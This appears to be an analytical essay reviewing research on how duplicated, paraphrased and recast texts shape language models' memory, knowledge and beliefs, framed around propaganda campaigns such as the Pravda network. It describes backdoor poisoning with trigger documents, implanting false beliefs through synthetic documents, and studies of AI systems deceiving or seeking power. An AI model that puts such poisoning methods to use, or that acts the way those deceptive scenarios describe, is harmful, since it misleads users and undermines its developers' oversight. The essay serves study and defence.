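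Under every rule here that compares the text itself, publishing the same text on 10,000 sites makes the statement appear at most twice as often as publishing it on one site that the crawler never misses. The first premise of the common argument therefore holds well for long, cleanly extracted texts. Publishing 10,000 separate texts has a very large advantage by this count, but this assumes that all of them pass the quality filters and that no developer removes texts because they have similar meanings.

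Leading laboratories seldom publish the rules that would show which row applies to their models.

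## What repetition does to word-for-word memory

A model might train on the 600-word statement once, 20 times, more than 100 times or, without any duplicate matching, 200,000 times. The number of copies strongly affects how well the model can recite the statement word for word.

### Testing whether a model remembers a passage

The most direct test of word-for-word memory is to give a model the start of a training passage and see whether it writes the rest. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, call a string extractable with *k* tokens of context if it follows a *k*-token prompt in the training data and the model reproduces it exactly from that prompt, choosing the most likely token at every step. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model writes "555-6789" when prompted with "My phone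 number is". According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), studies commonly use a 50-token prompt and require an exact match on the next 50 tokens.

A model can also complete a passage correctly by guessing, since any competent model can continue a list of consecutive numbers. Carlini and colleagues therefore gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had been trained on a different collection of text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had been trained on the passages.

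Short passages are especially unreliable evidence of memorization, because a model can sometimes predict text it never trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model with public training data, on Wikipedia. It correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5% of passages it had trained on and 1.8% of comparable passages it had not. About a quarter of the apparent recitation was therefore probably due to predictable text. A model that completes a dozen-word slogan may not have memorized it.

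Membership inference is a more sensitive test that estimates whether a passage was in the training data. It uses the model's loss, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. If the loss on a passage is unusually low, the model has probably trained on it. Some passages are easy for every model to predict, so researchers often divide the loss by a second model's loss on the same passage.

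They usually report the result as an AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen training passage gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen passage from outside the training data. Suppose three training passages score 9, 7 and 4, and three outside passages score 8, 3 and 2. The training passage scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the test separates the two groups perfectly.

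### The first measurements

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, had models with up to 1.5 billion parameters generate text freely and counted how often they reproduced 100-character sequences from their training data. A sequence present 10 times in the training data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as one present once. If frequency in the output were proportional to the number of copies, it would have appeared only 10 times as often. The increase is roughly the cube of the number of copies.

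Even heavily repeated sequences appeared less often in the output than in the training data, and those that occurred only once in training hardly ever appeared. Membership inference was close to chance for text present once, but its AUC reached 0.90 for text with many copies. Kandpal and colleagues also compared two models trained by Lee and colleagues. The one trained on deduplicated text reproduced about one-twentieth as much training text as the other.

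Carlini and colleagues instead used prompts to test whether GPT-Neo models could complete sequences that occurred between 2 and 900 times in their training data, an 825-gigabyte corpus called the Pile. The share of sequences that a model could complete rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, whether from 2 copies to 4 or from 400 to 800.

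These two results can both be true, even though one curve gets steeper with more copies and the other flattens out. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a passage comes up unprompted, which can vary by many orders of magnitude, while Carlini and colleagues measured the share of passages that pass a yes-or-no test, which cannot exceed 100%. Both found that models rarely recite text they have trained on once or only a few times. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports similar diminishing returns in a model with 3 billion parameters.

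Model size and prompt length, as well as the number of copies, affect how much text a model reproduces word for word. Among the GPT-Neo models, a tenfold increase in size raised the share of completed sequences by 19 percentage points. The largest, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of test sequences from 50-token prompts and 65% from 450-token prompts. Some passages with thousands of copies still failed the test, often because of trivial differences in punctuation or spacing.

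Carlini and colleagues also found a limit to deduplication. For sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4 corpus, removing repeated passages cut the share that a model could complete from 3.6% to 1.2%. Beyond about 100 copies, deduplication no longer helped. They suspected that the software had missed some copies, which is plausible for text that exists in many slightly different versions.

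### Controlling the number and timing of copies

All these studies relied on repetition that was already in the data. Text that people copy hundreds of times, such as software licences and website notices, differs from text that appears once, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from repetition alone. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing at random how often each passage would appear. They started with a deduplicated web corpus, removed documents that already contained their chosen book passages, biographies and test questions, and then inserted these passages up to 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

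The table gives the AUC of a simple loss-based test on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in the training data | Book passages | Biographies | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

This test detects almost no trace of a text after a single copy, but an unmistakable one after 64. A model needs to see more copies to recite a text word for word than to show a detectable change in loss. With Wikipedia passages, the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model showed a clear difference at 4 copies, while the exact-match test showed one only at 16.

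Wei and colleagues also found that the same number of copies left a weaker memory in models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. They conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the whole corpus. A count such as "64 copies" is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will remember a text unless the size of the corpus is also known.

Timing can matter as much. In six smaller models, Wei and colleagues inserted the passages only during certain parts of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorized more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. A few appearances of the statement in midtraining might therefore leave a stronger memory than the same number early in pretraining.

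The Hubble results allow a rough estimate for the statement. Olmo 3's pretraining mixture is about 12 times as large as the larger Hubble corpus, so if only relative frequency matters, 12 copies in Olmo 3 correspond to one in Hubble:

| Copies of the statement in Olmo 3's mixture | Copies with the same frequency in Hubble's 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 |
| 20 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 8 |
| 200,000 | about 17,000 |

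With 20 copies or fewer, the statement would probably leave little detectable word-for-word memory. With 100, membership inference might detect the statement, but the model might still be unable to recite it. With all 200,000, the model would almost certainly be able to recite it. The estimate is crude, because Wei and colleagues compared only two corpus sizes and larger models memorize text from fewer copies. But the last two rows are so far apart that even a considerable error would not close the gap. For verbatim memory, the common argument is right that deduplication removes most of what mass copying would otherwise achieve.

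### Memory across inexact copies

Models also build up word-for-word memory from versions of a text that differ slightly, which contradicts the assumption behind this conclusion that only the surviving copies count.

In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested this with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 100 public-domain books. They wrote a different 100-token passage for each book and inserted ten versions of it, including the original. They then fine-tuned the model on the books (trained the existing model further) and used membership inference to measure how well it had memorized the original passages.

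| What each book contained | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| The original only | 0.59 |

Versions with 4 changes were almost as effective as exact copies, and even those with about a third of their tokens changed had some effect. If the altered versions had contributed nothing, the two middle rows would have scored 0.59. The exact scores would not carry over to pretraining, because the books came to only 8.7 million tokens and the passages were therefore far more concentrated than they would be in a web corpus. The results also depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step.

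The expanded version of the study, which appeared in January 2026 as *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, covers four small models and measures the effect in a way that is easier to carry over. It finds the number of exact copies that would produce the same AUC as a set of inexact ones, and divides it by the number of inexact copies. A value of 0.5 therefore means that two inexact copies count for as much as one exact copy. For one of the models, GPT-Neo 1.3B, the values were:

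| Inexact copy of a 100-token passage | Value relative to an exact copy |
|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced at random | 0.43 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Replacing 15 tokens at random largely garbles a passage, yet the garbled versions increased verbatim memorization more than any of the paraphrases did. Paraphrases also increased it more when they shared more four-token runs with the original, from about 8 runs for Llama 3's paraphrases to 29 for GPT-4o's. Verbatim memory therefore seems to depend mostly on shared wording, at least in small models. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained from scratch may behave differently. Kazdan and colleagues give some reason to expect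 this. They found that a page and its translation affect training more similarly as models improve, but they did not test recitation.

Inexact copies are common in real training data. In the Pile, almost 30% of duplicated sequences had at least one other version that differed by no more than 4 tokens. The 2026 version took 100-token sequences that still occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a corpus from which near-duplicate documents had already been removed. From a scan of 5% of the corpus, it estimates that each sequence had on average around 4,000 more versions within 14 edits. Many come from templates, such as the Wikipedia articles on French communes, which repeat the same sentences with different names and figures. These remaining near-duplicates could explain why deduplication stopped helping with Carlini's most repeated sequences.

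If a pipeline leaves many lightly edited versions of the statement, a model may memorize their common wording nearly as well as if they were identical. If each paraphrase is worth 0.13 of an exact copy, 10,000 surviving paraphrases would do as much for memory of the original wording as 1,300 exact copies, whereas deduplication might leave only one of the identical texts. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the small experiments it comes from, and it applies only to paraphrases that follow one original closely, since auxiliary views and independently written texts would share much less wording. Still, it suggests that publishing many versions might work better than publishing many identical copies, even for making a model remember the original words, because so few of the identical copies reach the model.

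### What repetition does to the rest of the model

Repetition also affects how well a model handles text it has never seen. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens, most of them unique. When they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, so that repeats made up 10% of training, an 800-million-parameter model performed only as well as a model half its size.

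The damage was greatest at intermediate numbers of repeats. Repeating text a few times did little harm, and so did repeating a very small sample a very large number of times. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in the intermediate range, the model can memorize the repeated text, but only by using much of its capacity. The ability to copy a passage given in the prompt suffered most, falling to the level of a model a third the size when repeats made up only 3% of training.

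One campaign is unlikely to cause such damage. Wei and colleagues saw no loss of general ability when their inserted passages made up 0.08% of training, and even all 200,000 captures of the statement would make up a far smaller share of Olmo 3's mixture.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, studied a milder case, in which developers run out of text and go through the whole collection several times. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They describe the falling value of repeats with the formula

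D′ = U + U · R\* · (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R\* is a constant fitted to the experiments. D′ is the number of fresh tokens that would be as useful as all the passes combined. After R repeats, one more is worth e^(−R/R\*) times as much as a pass over fresh text, or about 37% as much when R equals R\*. If R\* is 15, four passes over the same text are worth about 3.7 passes over fresh text, 16 are worth about 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.

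Later work makes heavy repetition look worse. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared training runs on repeated text with runs on fresh text. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh data. But the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four or five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten in those trained on 300. Where they could compare a repeated run with a single pass over the same text, the repeated run ended up worse about a quarter of the time. The 2023 formula cannot describe this, because under it extra passes never do harm. They measured these values on models with at most 361 million parameters, so the exact numbers may not apply to large models.

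These results help explain why developers upsample, but they are much less informative about the effect of one statement, because they measure how well a model predicts unseen text in general. A second pass can improve general prediction almost as much as fresh data while adding very little to how much the model memorizes of any particular page.

### Reciting, knowing and believing

A model that can recite a text may not be able to use what is in it. Wei and colleagues inserted questions from WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, into the training data in one of two formats. When they asked the questions in the other format, the models did worse than on questions that had never been in the training data. The models also memorized invented chat logs, but their accuracy was close to chance when matching a username to the right description of that person.

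For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) invented events and described them in both structured fact sheets and documents such as news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. Models memorized the fact sheets very quickly, but training on them improved answers to questions about the events less than training on the varied documents did. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because there were far fewer fact sheets and the models went through them more often. Training on the documents also improved answers about events that had been left out, so some of the gain came from learning the style. Still, the results show that a model can memorize a text quickly without gaining more useful knowledge from it.

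Recitation is even weaker evidence of a model's opinions. A model may be able to recite both a manifesto and a well-known rebuttal of it, even though the two contradict each other. To find out whether the manifesto changed the model's views, researchers would have to ask about the manifesto's subject in different wording and compare the answers with those of a model that never trained on the text.

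A text may also have influenced a model that fails to recite it. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on passages from books, comparing the probability it gave to each 50-token continuation with its probabilities for similar text outside its training data. In some cases, a probability as low as 10^−27 was too high to explain without memorization. At that rate, the passage would come up about once in a billion billion billion samples, so an ordinary recitation test would miss it.

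Most of what a model learns is not stored as passages it can recite. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites some earlier estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. The other sequences must also influence the model, or developers could leave out at least 90% of the training data with no effect.

Varying the wording of a text may help a model recall its facts better than repeating it exactly. Wei and colleagues trained one set of models on exact copies of their invented biographies and another on paraphrases. With many repetitions, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better at supplying personal details from a name alone than the one trained on exact copies, although it had seen each version of the text less often.

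## What repetition and rewording do to knowledge and opinion

The fourth premise of the common argument is that varied wording teaches a model more than the same amount of repeated wording. The amounts must be equal because 10,000 varied texts could teach more than one surviving copy just by supplying more tokens. A fair test is to train two models on the same number of tokens about a subject, one on repeated text and the other on varied text, and then question both in wording that neither has seen.

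### Two earlier results that conflict

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography covering birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models, most with 124 million parameters, on these biographies alone for hundreds of passes. They then fine-tuned each model on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

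With one biography per person, the models could continue the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five versions per person, they answered 96.6%. Rewording accounts for only part of that rise:

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography per person | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, facts always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences shuffled into five orders | 70% |
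| Five wordings, each with its sentences shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography, with questions about half of the people mixed into pretraining | 86.6% |

Shuffling the sentences without changing a word helped more than rewording them. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal values partway through a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier could not identify the employer until just before it appeared in the text. The model had tied the employer to earlier facts, such as the birth date and university, so it could recite the biography but could not answer a question that gave only the name. With five shuffled versions, the classifier could identify all six facts as soon as the name appeared.

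The figure that bears on paraphrasing alone, with the order unchanged, is 41%.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found no lasting advantage for paraphrases under conditions much closer to real pretraining. They resumed the training of OLMo, an earlier model in the Olmo series, and inserted invented passages into its ordinary training text, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared ten times word for word, 100 training steps apart, while others were reworded each time. A step is one update of the model, here using 2,048 text sequences (the batch size).

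They then measured how much probability the model gave to the right ending of three kinds of sentence: ones copied from a passage, reworded ones, and ones that combined several of its facts. The probability rose each time the passage appeared, then fell until the next appearance. Identical copies raised it more than paraphrases did on all three kinds of sentence, but the gain usually faded faster. About 1,100 steps after the last appearance, the probability was about the same for copies and paraphrases. Across three stages of pretraining and the three kinds of sentence, the gain from identical copies faded faster in seven of nine comparisons, tied in one and faded more slowly in one.

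Chang and colleagues suggest that a model never learns a fact if its appearances are too far apart, because the model loses each small gain before it sees the fact again. In their experiment, repeats of a passage came about 420 million tokens apart. Twenty copies of the 600-word statement, spread evenly through Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, would be about 300 billion tokens apart, roughly 700 times as far. Ten thousand texts would be about 590 million tokens apart, close to the spacing in the experiment. If they are right, the model might retain almost nothing from 20 copies, while 10,000 texts could reinforce one another even if varied wording had no advantage of its own.

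### Equal budgets of copies, paraphrases and auxiliary views

*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of the premise. This group, which is not the Lee team that studied deduplication in 2021, collected 36 documents published too late for the OLMo-2 models to have trained on them: twelve computer science papers, twelve opinions from US federal appeals courts and twelve medical case reports.

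One language model paraphrased each document paragraph by paragraph, keeping headings and technical terms. Another recast the content as blog posts, textbook chapters and answers to a confused student's questions, in the style of the website Stack Exchange. This produced about 27 auxiliary views per document. The team then continued the training of OLMo-2 models for 100 steps, adding one of four kinds of text to every step:

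- the original document, repeated
- the original and nine paraphrases, in rotation
- the same rotation, plus a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question with its answer
- auxiliary views only

Every condition had the same number of tokens about the documents. Conditions without auxiliary views had extra repeats of the original or the paraphrases to make up the difference.

The test had two kinds of multiple-choice question. Factual questions came from single sentences in the original documents. Inference questions required the model to combine stated facts to reach a conclusion the document did not state. The table gives the results of the run closest to real pretraining, which used the 7-billion-parameter model with its original data and training schedule, at a batch size of 1,024.

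| Added text | Factual questions correct | Inference questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the experiment) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Repeating the original and paraphrasing it differed by only about one correct answer on the 322 inference questions. Adding auxiliary views to the paraphrases gained about 24 more correct answers. In this run, the premise therefore holds for auxiliary views but not for paraphrases alone, although even the best model got only half of the questions right.

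The gain on factual questions is more surprising, because the auxiliary views rarely repeat the documents' wording. They contained the exact answers to 33% of the factual test items, compared with 70% for the originals. Auxiliary views alone did worse than the originals at one task, completing statements that closely followed the documents' sentences. This fits the evidence that verbatim memorization depends on shared wording.

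Some of the advantage may depend on how much text the model gets. In another run, Lee, Huang and colleagues kept the budget at the size of the original documents, so auxiliary views replaced some of the copies and paraphrases. Adding auxiliary views to the paraphrases raised the inference score only from 41.5% to 42.4%, but using auxiliary views alone raised it to 46.5%.

Auxiliary views did little for the 1-billion-parameter model, began to help at 7 billion, and helped more at 13 and 32 billion. The pattern may continue in the much larger models that people now use, but the study included none of them. Auxiliary views also raised inference scores by 0.3 to 5.9 percentage points in five models from other series.

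Recasting the content in another genre seems to matter more than how many genres are used. Textbook chapters alone, blog posts alone and Stack Exchange answers alone gave nearly the same scores as a mixture of the three. The writing model's skill also mattered little. Factual scores ranged from 38.5% to 40.5% across eleven model setups for writing the recast versions, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases. The writing model's own knowledge of the subject made no visible difference.

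This strengthens the objection that developers already rewrite the documents they keep, since even a weak model's rewrites could give a single surviving copy some of the benefit of auxiliary views. The size of that benefit is uncertain, because setups that produced more total text tended to give better results, and Su and colleagues made only five rewrites per document, far fewer than 27.

### Why batch size matters

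Paraphrases did help when batches were small. In a separate experiment with six documents and a batch size of 64, repeating the original improved the 7-billion-parameter model's inferences for about 20 exposures. Performance then levelled off and fell sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving until about 40 exposures.

The repeated originals caught up with the paraphrases as batch size grew. At a batch size of 256, they did nearly as well on inference, and in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models they did slightly better on factual items. Lee, Huang and colleagues think this is because a larger batch contains more ordinary text. In a small batch, one repeated document strongly influences each update, and the model fits its exact wording at the expense of everything else. Other text in the batch counteracts this, as does varying the wording, so paraphrases add little when batches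 are already large.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the share of invented documents in the training text. When the share was half or all of the text, the models memorized the documents word for word, with no visible period of more general learning. The team therefore used 5% in its main experiments.

Batch size could also explain why the two earlier papers disagree. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 short sequences, or about 49,000 tokens. Chang and colleagues used about 4.2 million tokens, some 85 times as many. Lee, Huang and colleagues place the two papers at opposite ends of the range of batch sizes they studied. They also say that paraphrasing made learning worse in Chang's experiments, but Chang and colleagues report that paraphrased and repeated text produced equal results in the end.

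Batch size is probably not the whole explanation, because the experiments differed in other ways. Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on each biography hundreds of times and on no other text. Chang and colleagues showed their model each passage ten times, which is too few for identical text to stop helping, even in the small-batch experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested their models with questions in a new format, while Chang and colleagues had theirs complete sentences. Any of these differences could make paraphrases look more useful in one study than in the other.

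For text on the web, the results from large batches are the better guide, since developers normally pretrain with very large ones.

### What 100 steps can and cannot measure

Even the run closest to real pretraining used far more concentrated data. By the paper's token counts, text about the 36 documents made up about a tenth of every batch, or about 0.27% per document. If 10,000 texts of 600 words all made it into Olmo 3's mixture, they would make up about one token in 740,000, roughly 2,000 times less than a single document's share in that run.

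The timing was also unusual, because the team trained the model on each document at every step and tested it right after the last step. In Chang's experiment, identical copies were ahead at that point and lost their lead only later. The lead of auxiliary views might also shrink, or it might grow, over the rest of pretraining and later stages.

The original documents were long and technical, so a textbook chapter or blog post has much more to explain about them than about a 600-word statement with three or four claims. The result is good evidence that rewriting difficult material helps a model learn it, but weaker evidence about slogans or simple opinions.

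### Using and retrieving what a model has learned

Two other 2026 studies look at why a model can hold a fact but fail to use it. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught small Qwen3 models invented facts one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models trained on the same statement in two fixed formats. Others trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact and contrasts with common knowledge.

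Models trained on the repeated statement could often state the fact but not apply it, such as when asked whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted any answer containing the fact than when graders required the right conclusion. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Training for longer on the repeated statement did not consistently help.

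The difference became extreme when the models learned 20 facts in a row. Afterwards, those trained on repeated statements answered 1% of questions about the first 19 facts correctly, while those trained on varied examples answered 46%. But a follow-up experiment suggests that a fact's own variety was not what preserved it. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others, and varied the training examples for each part separately:

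| How the model learned the first fact | Correct after ten facts taught by repetition | Correct after ten facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Only the later training made a clear difference. The experiment used fine-tuning with a batch size of one, so it exaggerates the damage that repeated text does in pretraining. If the result carries over to pretraining at all, how long a model can use a published claim depends largely on text that other people wrote.

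Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, found that the ability to retrieve a fact can also come from unrelated text. They trained one copy of a small model on invented capital cities written only as plain statements, and another on the same capitals written in five forms, including a question and a line of dialogue. Both copies then trained on new capitals, written only as statements. The test was to complete a list entry such as "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had trained on. The first copy got none of the new capitals right, and the second got 97.7%.

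The earlier practice helped even when its answers were wrong or were about currencies instead of capitals. Rewording the statements did very little. When only 5% of the facts also appeared in other forms, the model retrieved 38.1% of the remaining facts, compared with 0.3% when the extra forms were just reworded statements. The model improved only slightly on phrasings that ended very differently from anything in the practice text.

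Allen-Zhu and Li saw the same kind of transfer. When they gave some of their invented people several biographies, the model's answers about people who had only one also improved. Real pretraining data is full of questions, lists and dialogues about other subjects, so a model may be able to answer questions about a claim that appeared in only one form. This weakens the case for varied wording, which helped most in experiments where the model had little other varied text to learn from.

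Translations of a text seem to add very little. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained bilingual models and inserted invented facts a set number of times in each language. When a model answered questions in one language, each occurrence of a fact in the other language helped between 0.9% and 5.9% as much as an occurrence in the language of the question. The highest figure came from the largest model, with 7 billion parameters. At these rates, 100 Arabic texts would improve a model's answers in English about as much as one to six English texts. Translations may help more in leading models, given what Kazdan and colleagues found about translated pages.

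### From knowing a claim to believing it

A model that can answer questions about a claim may still treat it as false, or as something that other people say. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposed three signs that a model believes a claim: the model uses it in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and has internal values for it that resemble those for true statements.

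Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 40,000 documents for each false fact, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. After training on documents saying that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, the model used the wrong temperature when writing software for an oven. Models trained this way usually kept to their false facts through a four-turn debate with another model.

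Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on paraphrases of one long description of the fact. They conclude that document variety was "a key driver" of how widely the model applied the belief. This agrees with the results on auxiliary views and extends them from knowing a fact to acting on it. But even with varied documents, the belief often did not hold up under scrutiny when the documents contradicted basic science, such as by claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

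Such experiments use a great deal of text on one claim, at the very end of training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents for each fact in its comparison models. These models resisted push-back better than models trained to accept whatever facts their prompt listed. A claim on the web, by contrast, competes with other claims throughout pretraining. Earlier work that Slocum and colleagues cite suggests that which claim a model learns depends partly on how often each one appears and partly on how reliable its sources seem. Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims and name value judgements as a gap in their work.

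### Why 250 documents can install a trigger

One well-known result seems to suggest that far fewer texts are enough. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each containing a fixed trigger phrase followed by random tokens. Models of every size wrote gibberish whenever the trigger appeared if they had been trained on 250 of these documents, but not if they had been trained on 100. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

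Each document opened with a different piece of ordinary text and had its own random tokens, so the documents shared only the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not compare them with 250 identical documents, so the experiment does not test repetition against variety.

The experiment also did not test belief. The models behaved normally without the trigger, as the researchers intended, whereas a change of opinion should show up in answers to many questions, however users phrase them. Nothing else in the training data indicated what should follow the trigger, but a claim about a war or a politician competes with all the other text on the subject. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many texts it takes to change a model's opinion.

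The result also seems to conflict with the Hubble experiments, in which models remembered text less well when the same number of copies appeared in a larger corpus. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution in their larger training sets, but 250 documents worked about equally well when Souly and colleagues trained their two smallest model sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. A single response to a rare phrase may be easier to learn than a whole passage. The response can fade, though. After the team taught models to switch from English to German at a trigger, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

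### Documents about how an AI behaves

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether pretraining text can change how a model tends to act. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. In some runs they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems acted well in one version of these documents and deceived people or sought power in another.

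They then prompted each model to answer as an AI assistant, gave it scenarios with two possible actions, and counted how often it chose the harmful one. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. Some scenarios had matching documents in the training data, while others came from textbooks for which the team had written no documents.

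| Training data | Harmful choices, scenarios with matching documents | Harmful choices, scenarios without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| With documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| With documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |

The effect of the good examples carried over to scenarios the documents did not cover, so the models had learned more than a set of answers. The effect also lasted through the later training stages. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the assistant trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text.

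Six language models wrote about 15 million highly varied documents, with roughly 2,800 good and 2,800 bad examples for each matching scenario. The documents took the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. But Tice and colleagues never compared this collection with a few documents repeated to the same total length, so we can't tell from their results how much of the effect came from variety.

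The closest comparison was between different kinds of positive text in midtraining. Two collections of long stories with admirable characters worked much worse than the documents about specific dilemmas. Much of the stories' text was plot and scenery, and their settings had less in common with the test. This probably shows that relevance matters, and that a new genre doesn't help much if it obscures the message.

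Variety and volume did not guarantee an effect either. The bad examples were about as numerous and varied as the good ones, yet they raised harmful choices by only 6 points and made no difference in scenarios without matching documents. After the later training stages, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier for later training to remove. Someone who publishes thousands of texts to push a model in one direction could therefore have little effect, or push it the other way.

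The amounts of text were also far beyond what most publishers could supply. One percent of Olmo 3's pretraining mixture would be about 59 billion tokens, or 74 million texts as long as the 600-word statement. Late training required much less text. When the team added 500 million tokens of good examples only at the very end of base-model training, the assistant made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. But 500 million tokens is still about 625,000 such texts, and the developer decides what goes into the last stage.

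A narrower aim might take fewer texts, since these documents covered 2,671 different scenarios. They were also written to fit the test, unlike state-scripted news and planted comments. The change was fairly specific, as models with and without the added documents gave much the same answers on a standard personality test covering traits such as openness and extraversion.

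## Campaigns that republish the same text

Russian propaganda networks republish existing articles in very large numbers, so they offer a test outside the laboratory of the argument that copying has limited payoff. The best-known is the Pravda network, a group of websites that repost pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign information operations, reported on some of the sites in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The sites were still carrying material from sanctioned Russian media two years later, according to *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

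### How the Pravda network works

The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) counts 97 distinct sites behind 182 domains and subdomains. Most target a country, and others target a language, an organisation such as NATO or a politician such as Emmanuel Macron. Software produces everything they publish by copying and translating posts from Telegram channels and articles from outlets such as the state broadcaster RT and the news agency TASS.

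Few people read these sites. The one aimed at the United States had 955 visits in December 2024, and none of the sites has a search function. The American Sunlight Project concludes that the operators are probably writing for crawlers and hope to influence language models, a practice it calls "LLM grooming". It infers this from the sites' design, and it also considers a simpler motive, which is to saturate the web so that people see the claims more often.

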